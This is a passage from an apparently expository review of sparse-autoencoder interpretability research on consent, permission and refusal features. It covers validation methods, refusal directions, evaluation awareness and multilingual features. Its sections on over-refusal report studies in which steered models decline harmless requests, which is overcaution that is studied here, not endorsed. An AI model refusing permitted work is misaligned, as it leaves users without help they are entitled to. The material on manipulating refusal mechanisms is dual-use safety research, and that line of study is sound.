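| Wanted | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Did not want | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The effect of wanting is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

$$\frac{4.0 + 3.8}{2} - \frac{0.6 + 0.5}{2} = 3.90 - 0.55 = 3.35$$

The effect of agreement is the average of the left column minus the average of the right:

$$\frac{4.0 + 0.6}{2} - \frac{3.8 + 0.5}{2} = 2.30 - 2.15 = 0.15$$

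This feature represents wanting, not consent. A researcher who had compared only glad acceptances with reluctant refusals would have seen 4.0 against 0.5 and might well have concluded that it represented consent. The mistake would show up only when the unit responded to a description of a woman who is attracted to a colleague but turns down a kiss.

Whether 0.15 is small depends on how much the activations vary among texts of the same kind. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, divides the difference by the pooled standard deviation, which measures this variation. If the pooled standard deviation were 1.0, agreement would have a d of 0.15, which is negligible by convention, and wanting would have a d of 3.35, which is very large.

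A unit with the opposite pattern, high in the left column and low in the right, would only be a feature for agreement. To count as a consent feature, it must also respond less when the person agrees under threat, so the researcher needs another set of examples in which the same "yes" follows either a request or a threat. Matched pairs like these matter even more for detecting harm, where harmless and harmful messages can look almost identical. Testing for permission requires another contrast, between someone with the authority to say yes and someone without it, such as a bicycle's owner and a housemate who lends it out.

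### Choose on one half, score on the other

An SAE has so many units that some will separate any small set of texts by luck. Suppose a researcher has five texts in which people agree and five in which they refuse, and every unit responds at random. The chance that a given unit activates more strongly on all five agreements than on any of the refusals is 1 in 252. About 520 of the 131,072 units at one layer of a large SAE would therefore reach an AUROC of 1.0 on those ten texts by chance.

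The remedy is to select units on one half of the texts and measure them on the other. Of the 520 units that passed by chance, only about two would pass again on ten new texts. Real units are not random and are mostly inactive, so the true numbers would differ, but the risk is the same. All versions of a situation, including paraphrases and translations, must stay in the same half. Otherwise the second half would contain situations already used for selection.

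*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models internally distinguish tests from real use, is a good example of this separation. Its directions come from 16 pairs of prompts, where each pair presents the same task framed as a test and as normal use. The researchers then tested the directions on four unrelated datasets and compared each direction with random ones. In one of the six models, the activation at the last token separated the two framings only in the first few layers and was close to chance after that, so the researchers also averaged the score over all tokens. A consent study should also choose its layer and token position on the first half, because trying every combination can produce a good result by chance.

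### Take the word out, then put it in

A unit that passes the second half may still be responding to a particular word rather than the concept. The researcher can check this by rewriting the texts without the obvious words. For example, "Go ahead, it's on the shelf" gives consent without using "yes", "agree" or "consent". The researcher can also add the obvious words to texts where nobody agrees to or wants anything. "The committee's work was found wanting" contains "wanting" but doesn't express desire.

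Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran both tests on supposed reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 units whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. They found the tokens that activated each unit most and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the units, depending on the combination. For the remaining units, they had a language model write counterexamples, both non-reasoning texts that activated the units and paraphrases of genuine reasoning that did not. No unit passed all the tests.

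They also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Assume an activation has a stable part caused by a word and a variable part caused by everything else about the behaviour, spread over many directions. An idealised sparse code minimises the same sum as basic SAE training, with $\lambda$ again the weight on activity, but its directions are fixed, perpendicular and of length 1. The solution shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to zero if its size was $\lambda/2$ or less. Suppose the word contributes 3 along one direction, and everything else contributes 1 along each of nine others. Both parts have the same length, since $\sqrt{9} = 3$. With $\lambda = 2$, the word's coordinate falls to 2 and the other nine become zero.

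Ma and colleagues prove that the expected amount recovered from the spread-out part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Their model is deliberately simple and describes only how the code is computed, not how an SAE learns. It still seems to fit consent quite well, because the word "consent" stays the same while people can agree in many ways, such as nodding, opening a door or saying "if you must".

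Reading one token at a time may be part of the problem. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes SAEs that work on chunks of text. It tests them on reasoning with the cue words removed, and on texts that keep the cue words but lose the reasoning. One version detected reasoning in the first kind of text but not in the second. Consent often depends on several sentences, so chunks may suit it better too, but this hasn't been tested.

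### A warning from "must"

Another risk is that models may give too much weight to modal words, including permission words, even when answering a direct question. Park, Lee and Choi (2025) studied this for obligation in *Deontological Keyword Bias*. They took several hundred everyday sentences, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and made versions with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They then asked models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it expresses a duty. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

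| Model | No modal word | With a modal word | With a negated modal word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemma 9B | 1% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen 7B | 2% | 88% | 92% |

People also respond to these words, but less sharply. When 100 people rated obligation on a scale up to 5, adding "must" to everyday sentences raised their average from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

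The wording of the question may explain some of this. "I must play with the boy's cars" has the grammar of a duty, so a model that answers yes isn't simply wrong. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence demands compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models almost stopped answering yes for the everyday sentences, although others continued to. Giving the models four worked examples and asking them to explain their reasoning cut the average rate from 88% to 28%. In 110 scenarios where something prevented a person from meeting an obligation, adding modal words had no consistent effect on whether models answered that the person still had to comply.

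The study doesn't show that permission features fail in the same way, because it measured answers rather than features, used only English, and left out "may" and "can" as too ambiguous. But it suggests checking that a permission feature responds to "help yourself" and not to "it may rain", and that it separates "you may come in" from "you may not come in". In the obligation study, negation hardly changed most models' answers. That is defensible for obligations, since "must not" also states one, but negating a permission reverses its meaning.

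### Other senses and other languages

The word "consent" often appears where nobody is deciding whether to agree, as in website consent banners, hospital consent forms and age-of-consent laws. Judging by the catalogue units, these uses could easily dominate a feature. One unit in Gemma 2 9B is labelled as relating to ethical approval and informed consent, but it also raises the model's scores for "insure" and "bonded", which suggests that it represents official paperwork more than anyone's agreement.

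The test therefore needs texts from each of these areas, some with an act of consent and some without. A feature for consent should respond when a patient tells a surgeon to go ahead, but not to a blank consent form, an explanation of how a website stores consent records, or a summary of the law on the age of consent. If it responds only to the last three, it is tracking a subject area rather than consent.

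For multilingual tests, native speakers should write the four versions of each situation from a description of who wants what and who agrees. Translations would carry over English constructions and miss sentences like the Korean one that gives permission without a modal word. Whether the English labels hold in other languages is a separate question. The presence of "permiso" in the list for a Gemma unit is at most a hint that they might.

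Having a language model write the test texts would be cheaper, but the texts could be too formal, even in English. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, compared human and AI writing in several collections and found that the models used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people do today, but used formal words such as "must" and "cannot" as often or more. Real requests and refusals tend to be informal, so these texts could be unlike the messages that a moderation tool has to read.

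### Steer, and measure what changes

The tests so far concern what a feature responds to, while steering tests whether it influences what the model writes. A researcher could give the model the opening of a story in which someone asks a character for a favour, add the candidate direction and let the model continue. Judges who do not know which stories were steered would then rate separately whether the character wanted to help and whether she agreed. A feature for wanting should make characters more eager to help without necessarily making them agree. If the main change is that the word "consent" appears more often, the direction controls the use of that word rather than wanting. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a unit for "wait" could likewise change a model's style without showing that the unit represents reflection.

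Ronge and colleagues found that steering works but is hard to control. With a coefficient of 2 on the coffee unit, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With a coefficient of 10 on the regret unit, it continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story. The regret result is encouraging for anyone looking for attitudes such as reluctance.

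The tennis unit was harder to steer with. Without steering, the model gave baseball as its favourite sport. A coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer and added basketball, but not tennis. At 2, the model wrote about tennis before moving on to other sports. Suitable coefficients ranged from 2 for the coffee unit to 15 for a unit about hypothetical statements. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

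Steering can also show that a feature's label is wrong. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coff" unit, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A similar test would suit the "consens" unit in Gemma 2 27B. If suppressing it only made the model avoid the word, and characters in its stories still agreed and refused as before, the unit would be of little use as a consent feature.

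The right strength varies, so the researcher should choose it on the first half of the texts and then keep it fixed. Otherwise, the researcher could try many strengths until one gives the desired story by luck. A random direction remains the natural control.

### Compare with counting words

An AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline, because simple cues often do much better than guessing. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies models given conflicting instructions, provides a fairer one, a classifier that used only facts about the instructions, such as their type. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) was 0.80, while the best probe's was 0.97. The probe scored 47 points above guessing but only 17 above this classifier.

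The obvious baseline for consent counts words such as "yes", "no", "sure", "sorry" and "want", with weights fitted on the first half of the texts. It may do well on ordinary messages, because people who agree often use these words. Its AUROC should fall towards 0.5 on the paraphrases without key words, and a feature that keeps a high AUROC there is responding to something other than the listed words.

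## The model's own refusal

Interpretability researchers have studied refusal far more than wanting, permission or consent, but nearly all of their work on refusal is about chatbots that refuse their users. A user might paste in a dialogue in which a tenant refuses to let her neighbour into her flat. If the user asks for a summary, the chatbot writes one, so the text describes a refusal but the model doesn't refuse. If the user asks how to pick the tenant's lock, the chatbot will probably refuse, whether or not the tenant in the dialogue invited the neighbour in.

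A feature for model refusal should respond to the user's request, whatever the tenant answers, while a feature for described refusal should depend only on the tenant's answer. Evidence that a feature tracks the model's refusal is therefore not evidence that it tracks described refusal. A refusal direction is usually the difference between the model's mean activations on requests it should decline and on harmless ones, measured just before the reply begins. Neither set of requests has to describe anyone declining anything, so there is no particular reason to expect the direction to respond to such descriptions. It might still do so, perhaps because people and chatbots both say "I'm sorry, but I can't", but only a separate test could show that.

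### The single-direction account

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in a wide range of open models. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse even harmless requests. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a write-up of a short follow-up project, describes three rough stages. In the early and middle layers, the model computes from the prompt whether to refuse. The middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across the prompt. The later layers produce a refusal if this signal is strong.

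The project investigated the first stage in Gemma 2 2B. Let $s$ be the score along the refusal direction at layer 15, read at the last token before the reply, and let $h$ be an activation at layer 5. The gradient of $s$ gives the effect on the score of a small change to each number in $h$. Its dot product with the direction $d_i$ of an SAE unit estimates how strongly that unit pushes the model towards refusal:

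$$r_i = \nabla_h s \cdot d_i$$

The researchers added up these values over the prompt's tokens and tested the highest-scoring units by steering. One prompt asked for a strategy for hugging a person, which the model normally answers with friendly advice. The top three units had labels about sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Adding the domination unit's direction produced a refusal stating that hugging someone without their consent is assault. Adding the refusal direction itself also produced a refusal, which mentioned mutual consent.

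A chatbot can mention consent in a refusal even when nobody in the prompt has agreed to or declined anything, so an apparent consent feature that is active on those words may have more to do with the refusal than with consent. The reason it states may also not be the real one. A reader of the write-up commented that models seem to refuse first and write a justification afterwards, and that they invent reasons when steered into refusing something innocent. The project also used only three hand-written prompts, chosen to be near the border between compliance and refusal.

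### Several directions, one control

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed 11 refusal directions in each of three chat models. Six came from requests that raise safety or policy problems, such as requests for help with a crime. Two came from requests a chatbot can't fulfill, including some that treat it as a person with a body. Two came from requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and the last came from XSTest, a benchmark that contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

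In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two different categories of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories. The directions formed two broad groups, one for safety and policy and the other for missing abilities or information.

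Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma along each direction and gave it 200 requests, half of which it should have refused and half of which were harmless. The table shows five of the directions. The first figure in each cell is the refusal rate for requests it should have refused, and the second is the rate for harmless ones.

| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
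|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 95%, 25% | 97%, 59% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Help with crime | 95%, 22% | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Professional advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95%, 24% | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% | 100%, 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% | 98%, 88% |

Every direction makes the model refuse nearly everything when applied strongly enough, though the strength needed varies. The crime direction at strength 30 gives almost the same pair of figures as the direction for treating the model as a person at strength 60. This is why Joad and colleagues describe the directions as one control knob. The first figure is a weak test of this, because it is already above 90% in the first column and can't differ much. The comparison with no steering is also doubtful. By design, the unsteered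 model should have refused half of the harmless requests, but with the weakest steering towards refusal, it refused only 20% to 29% of them.

A shared component would explain how such different directions can act as one control. Suppose, for example, that activations have three numbers and a model refuses whenever the first is 3 or more. The other two affect only the wording of the refusal. A high second number produces "I don't understand", and a high third produces "that would be illegal". Two refusal directions, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Starting from (1, 0, 0), adding the first direction twice gives (3, 2, 0), and adding the second twice gives (3, 0, 2). The model refuses in both cases but uses different words. A researcher who recorded only whether it refused would see no difference between the two directions.

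SAEs provide some evidence of a shared component in real models. At each of three layers in Gemma, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 units for each of the 11 categories by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on accepted harmless ones. At each layer, between 878 and 893 units ranked in the top 1,000 for every category. Many other units made the top 1,000 for only one or a few categories, and these were associated with a subject or a style of refusal, such as legal disclaimers. The shared core is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Ten of the categories used the same pool of harmless requests, so a unit that is rarely active on that pool is more likely to rank highly in all ten. A cutoff of 1,000 is also very generous, given that steering worked best with about 10 units and lower-ranked ones added noise.

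The direction used to steer a model can change how it words a refusal. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person replied that an AI isn't capable of stealing. Steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. In Gemma, all refusals along the first direction cited the model's limitations. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the same direction most often produced refusals about safety or ethics, so the link between direction and refusal style is much weaker in those models.

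These units' labels are no more reliable than those on Neuronpedia. GPT-4 labelled one unit as requests for harmful public messages when it saw examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported formats when it saw examples from only one dataset. It labelled another as malicious coercive messages, but the examples were of users asking a chatbot to write such messages. The unit might respond to those requests and not to a threat that somebody has received, so it may not be a coercion feature.

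### Refusing from ignorance

A chatbot may also decline because it doesn't know the answer or the user has left something out. These refusals seem to have some features of their own. Joad and colleagues found two units that appeared in only one category, both for requests for exact predictions of the future, and other units for requests to transcribe audio or translate material that the model can't process. But a unit labelled as requests for impossible knowledge was active across all the datasets, so the separation from other refusals is only partial. Sadeghi and Becker's "I don't know" directions also belong in this group, since steering along them increased abstentions on factual questions unrelated to harm.

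The opposite test, weakening refusal signals, supports the same conclusion, because it removed safety refusals but only some of the refusals caused by missing information or abilities.

People in texts also refuse for different reasons. "I can't tell you" may mean that the speaker doesn't know or that she would rather not say, and only the second concerns her willingness. A feature for refusals due to ignorance could respond to her words without helping to show what she wants.

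### Judging a request harmful and declining it

Most requests that a model should refuse are harmful, so a refusal direction could represent harm, the act of declining or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying mistakes, which are harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. In three chat models, they read the activation at the last token of the request and again at the end of the fixed markers that separate the request from the reply. They then compared each activation $h$ with two averages:

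$$m(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive value means that the activation is closer to those of correctly refused harmful requests. At the end of the request, the values mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or accept a harmful one. At the end of the markers, they reflected whether the model then refused.

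The difference in means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second gives a refusal direction. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2 7B, but both can cause refusals. In Llama 3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

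Counting refusals therefore can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues solved this by asking after each request whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which models also use to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", as though the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No". This suggests that the refusal direction affects the form of the reply more than any assessment of the request.

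Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar division in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Harm units, which often respond to a dangerous word in the request, influence refusal units later in the network. Intervening on the harm units suppressed the refusal units at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random units. Across seven categories of harm, a small set of shared units (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) influenced refusal more than the units specific to a category. Yeo and colleagues describe the shared units as related to concepts such as compliance and approval. A search for permission features could easily return units with labels like these, even though here they mainly affect whether the chatbot complies with its user.

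One of Joad and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with a clean separation. They held harmfulness constant by comparing harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless requests that it accepted. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, whereas the same comparison for harmful requests gave roughly 0.5 to 0.7. If the usual direction represented only declining, both comparisons should have produced something close to it. However, wrongly refused requests are scarce, and Joad and colleagues found the direction derived from them less stable than the others, so the 0.10 may partly reflect a mixture of different mistakes.

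### Over-refusal and the cost of stronger refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request. XSTest, for example, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can help catch such errors. A detector using it correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that their three models had refused. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe requests, correctly classified between 50% and 84.4%.

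Strengthening refusal makes the problem worse. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 units on one layer and found fewer than 100 units that were active while the model refused a single dangerous request. From these, they chose the unit that raised refusals most consistently on a sample of other requests and fixed its activation at 10 or 12.

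| Measure | No steering | Strength 10 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (exam questions) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

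The model never refused a question in the last three rows, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. Much of the loss may also come simply from steering the activations so strongly.

Instructing the model to consider safety was less effective than steering on WildGuard's harmful requests, of which the model refused 69.5%, but it hardly changed accuracy on MMLU or GSM8K. It also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions to 55.2%, more than steering did. A detector that only reads a feature has none of these side effects, because it leaves the activations unchanged.

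### Characters who refuse

No published study appears to have tested a refusal direction on stories or dialogues in which a character refuses. Joad and colleagues, for example, read their SAE units only at the token just before the chatbot's reply. Some work on chatbots' answers does distinguish the model's own refusals from a character's. The grading rubric in *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of role-playing chatbots, counts only clear statements that the model is unwilling or unable to do the task, and excludes answers given in a character's voice. But the rubric applies to finished replies, so it can't show whether the same features are active when the model refuses and when a character does.

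There is reason to expect some overlap between features for chatbot refusals and human refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies chatbot refusals using research on how people refuse. Its categories include delaying the refusal, praising the request first and suggesting a better alternative, which people also do. A feature that responds to these forms might be active for polite refusals by both chatbots and people.

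A model could distinguish its own refusal from someone else's if its activations recorded who was declining. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how Qwen3 32B keeps track of characters. Each of their 10,000 prompts described eight characters, each with one trait, such as patience or honesty. Probes on the activations at the ends of sentences could recover the current character's trait and usually the previous character's too. The probes for the current and previous characters used almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights.

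When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the model again used one set of directions for the current character and another for the previous one, regardless of which speaker was describing them. Bogdan and Lindsey did not test refusal, but if it is represented in the same way as the traits, a direction for "the current character declines" would not show whether that character was the assistant.

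Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models represent the assistant's messages differently from others. They presented the same text as a message from the assistant, the user or the system (the operator's instructions). In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the assistant's message from the other two, and seven of those 13 models could also recognise it as their own when asked. Some models therefore have information that a refusal feature could use to tell speakers apart, but others may not. Even in the 13, the distinction applies to whole messages, not to the characters within them. If a chatbot writes a story in which a tenant says no, her refusal is part of the assistant's message, just as the chatbot's own refusal would be.

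First-person words don't show whether a refusal is the model's own either. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet labelled as text in which speakers or writers refer to themselves with words like "I" and "me". If the label is right, the feature should respond to a character's "I won't" as well as a chatbot's. They also caution that a feature for a quality such as self-awareness can be active in a model that lacks that quality. By the same reasoning, an active feature for unwillingness would not show that the model is unwilling.

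To test this directly, a researcher could write the tenant's dialogue in two versions, one in which she refuses and one in which she invites the neighbour in, and follow each with different requests. The two kinds of feature should then behave as follows.

| Tenant's answer | User's request | Model-refusal feature | Described-refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | A summary | Low | High |
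| Invites him in | A summary | Low | Low |
| Refuses | How to pick her lock | High | High |
| Invites him in | How to pick her lock | High | Low |

The dialogue should come before the request, with the refusal direction measured at the end of the tenant's answer and again just before the chatbot's reply. The model hasn't processed the request at the first point, so if the score there is higher when the tenant refuses, it reflects her refusal. The second score could reflect both her answer and the request.

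Picking the lock is also more sinister after she has refused, so a harmfulness feature might be mistaken for one that tracks her answer. A third request, for a phone number that the dialogue doesn't contain, would reduce this problem and also test refusal due to lack of knowledge. Her refusals should vary in wording, from a chatbot-like "I'm sorry, but I can't" to an indirect excuse about having to get up early. Otherwise, the test might detect only a shared phrase.

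To test the effect on output by steering, the researcher would add the refusal direction and ask the model to continue a story that stops just after the neighbour asks to come in. If the model declines to write any more, the direction controls model refusal. If it continues and the tenant turns the neighbour away more often than with a random direction, the direction also affects described refusal. The second result is quite possible, because Zhao and colleagues found that their refusal direction favours "No" even as the answer to a factual question.

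## Which features languages share

Most of the tests described so far used English text. A feature found in English will help with messages in another language only if the model also uses it there. Models share many features across languages, and the best evidence comes from grammar. Other features depend on the writing system, and even a shared feature may respond less reliably in a language that was rare in the model's training data.

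### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues studied grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense in two open models: Llama-3-8B, which was trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each category in each language, they trained a probe on middle-layer activations summed over each sentence's tokens. They then estimated how strongly each SAE unit influenced the probe's answer and listed the top 32.

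The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One unit was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The two models gave broadly similar results, so training mostly on English doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning shared features.

To test whether the probes needed these units, the researchers removed every unit that appeared in the lists of at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those units lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

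The researchers also checked whether the model uses such units by changing the activation of a single one while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned present tense into past or singular into plural, and seldom affected other grammatical categories. For some categories, changing one unit was not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the change for each category and language, and some outputs broke down. Some units that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the translations.

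Two problems could complicate the search for a shared consent feature. First, a unit can work in many languages without representing a single notion. Different grammatical categories had 13.9% of their shared units in common on average, and singular number and masculine gender had 40.6% in common. Second, the SAEs learned from mostly English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent rare, language-specific features weakly or not at all. If so, a list of the top 32 units may leave out patterns found in only one language and make languages look more alike than they are. Brinkmann and colleagues did check that their SAEs could reconstruct activations for other languages, which makes this problem less severe but doesn't rule it out.

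### Counting shared units in Tiny Aya

Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* covers more languages and every kind of feature. Tiny Aya is a small model built for more than 70 languages. The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 units on layer 28 of the model's 36. They then ran about 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 61 languages through it and sorted the units by the languages in which they were active.

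| Type of unit | Where it is active | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Broadly, across scripts | 12,504 | 76% |
| Mixed | Fits none of the other types | 2,640 | 16% |
| Script-specific | At least half of its activity is in one script | 975 | 6% |
| Language-specific | At least 60% of its activity is in one language | 226 | 1.4% |

The universal units include one that responds to ordinal numbers in six scripts. But the sorting is based only on how often a unit is active in each language, not on what activates it. A unit that responded to verbs of wanting in Thai and to commas in Polish would also count as universal. The 76% also depends on the settings. About 140 units were active per token during these counts, compared with 64 during training, so some weakly active units probably ended up in the universal group. The researchers are more confident that most units are shared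 than they are in the exact percentage.

Their first count of language-specific units was badly wrong. It found 941, of which 752 were for Irish, because an average Irish token activates about 645 units, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Suppose a unit accounts for one in every thousand activations in each of these three languages. Over 1,000 tokens of each, it would be active 645 times in Irish, 143 times in English and 90 times in Gujarati. Irish would have 73% of the total, so the unit would pass the 60% test despite having no preference for Irish.

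The researchers corrected this by giving every language the same total activity before calculating the shares. In the example, each language would then have a third. The correction reduced the count to 226, but 93 of those units still belonged to Irish, and Irish and Welsh together had 52%. Forty of the 61 languages had one unit or none. Cohere Labs therefore advises against reading much into the count for any single language. The researchers had not tried other thresholds. The SAE's training text also left out six African languages, including Hausa and Zulu, so a low count for a language may reflect the SAE more than the model.

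Andrylie and colleagues found an even smaller share in Llama 3.2 1B, with 540 language-specific units among about two million across all layers. They measured how evenly each unit's activity was spread over 15 languages:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is language $k$'s share, after adjusting for the amount of text. A unit active in only one language has $H = 0$, and one equally active in all 15 has $H = \ln 15 \approx 2.71$. The researchers also required a unit to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of sentences in its language. This rules out units for particular words. A unit just for the Turkish verb "want", for example, would be missed because most Turkish sentences don't contain the verb.

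The two studies also covered different layers. In Llama, units specific to one language were mostly in the middle and late layers, while units shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle ones. The Tiny Aya figures come from a single layer in the last third of the model, and an earlier layer might well give a different split.

### Units that follow the script

The strongest evidence against sharing comes from Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used the same entropy measure to find units associated with particular languages in four Llama and Gemma models. They then took text from languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Hindi, rewrote it in Latin letters and searched again. If the units represented the language itself, both searches should have found roughly the same ones.

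The original and romanized versions of a text shared few units. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama 3.2 1B, the index was typically below 0.3 between the original and romanized versions, and close to zero between romanized text and English. Removing the accent marks from romanized Hindi produced another largely separate set of units. Larger models showed the same pattern, although they could translate romanized text fairly well.

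Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap with the original text was often above 0.7. The units therefore seem to depend more on characters and words than on sentence structure.

The researchers also tested what these units do by replacing their activations with the average from another language. They measured the effect on perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Replacing English values with Hindi ones in units found only for ordinary English text raised perplexity by 50%, while the same change in random units slightly lowered it. Replacing Hindi values with English ones in the Hindi units made the model switch to fluent English. Replacing values in units that had survived romanization changed perplexity by only about 5% in either direction. The script-bound units therefore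 help determine which language the model writes.

These findings don't show that romanized Hindi has separate features for meaning. The search selects units that distinguish one language from others, and units that respond to characters do this easily. It would discard a unit for wanting that responded equally in Hindi, English and Thai, because that unit would have high entropy. Verma and colleagues think that language-neutral components exist alongside the script-specific ones.

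### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian allows a cleaner test because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple rule converts one to the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared 300 sentences in both scripts with their English and Russian versions. He recorded which SAE units were active at the last token in each layer of Gemma 3 27B and averaged the overlap across layers.

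| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

If each text activated 15 units, an overlap of 0.39 would mean that two texts shared about eight of them, and 0.13 would mean that they shared three or four. Texts that have only their meaning in common therefore still activate many of the same units.

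Karne then tested individual units that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described a subject, such as "Olympic athletes". A unit with such a label should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian. The table shows how often these units failed to respond to the Serbian version.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
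|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the units missed Serbian text about four times as often as they missed English paraphrases, and they missed Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as Latin script. For example, the "Olympic athletes" unit was active for a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. The label is correct but doesn't show that the unit may fail to respond in another script. A similar unit labelled "coercion" could pass every English test and still miss a third of the Serbian cases.

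The comparison with English somewhat exaggerates the problem. Karne selected the units because they responded to the English and Russian versions, which gave those two languages an advantage over Serbian. Reading only the last token may also have produced some misses, since a unit could have responded earlier in the sentence. And when one unit fails, a more general one may take its place. The gap between the two Serbian scripts is harder to dismiss, because neither script was used in the selection.

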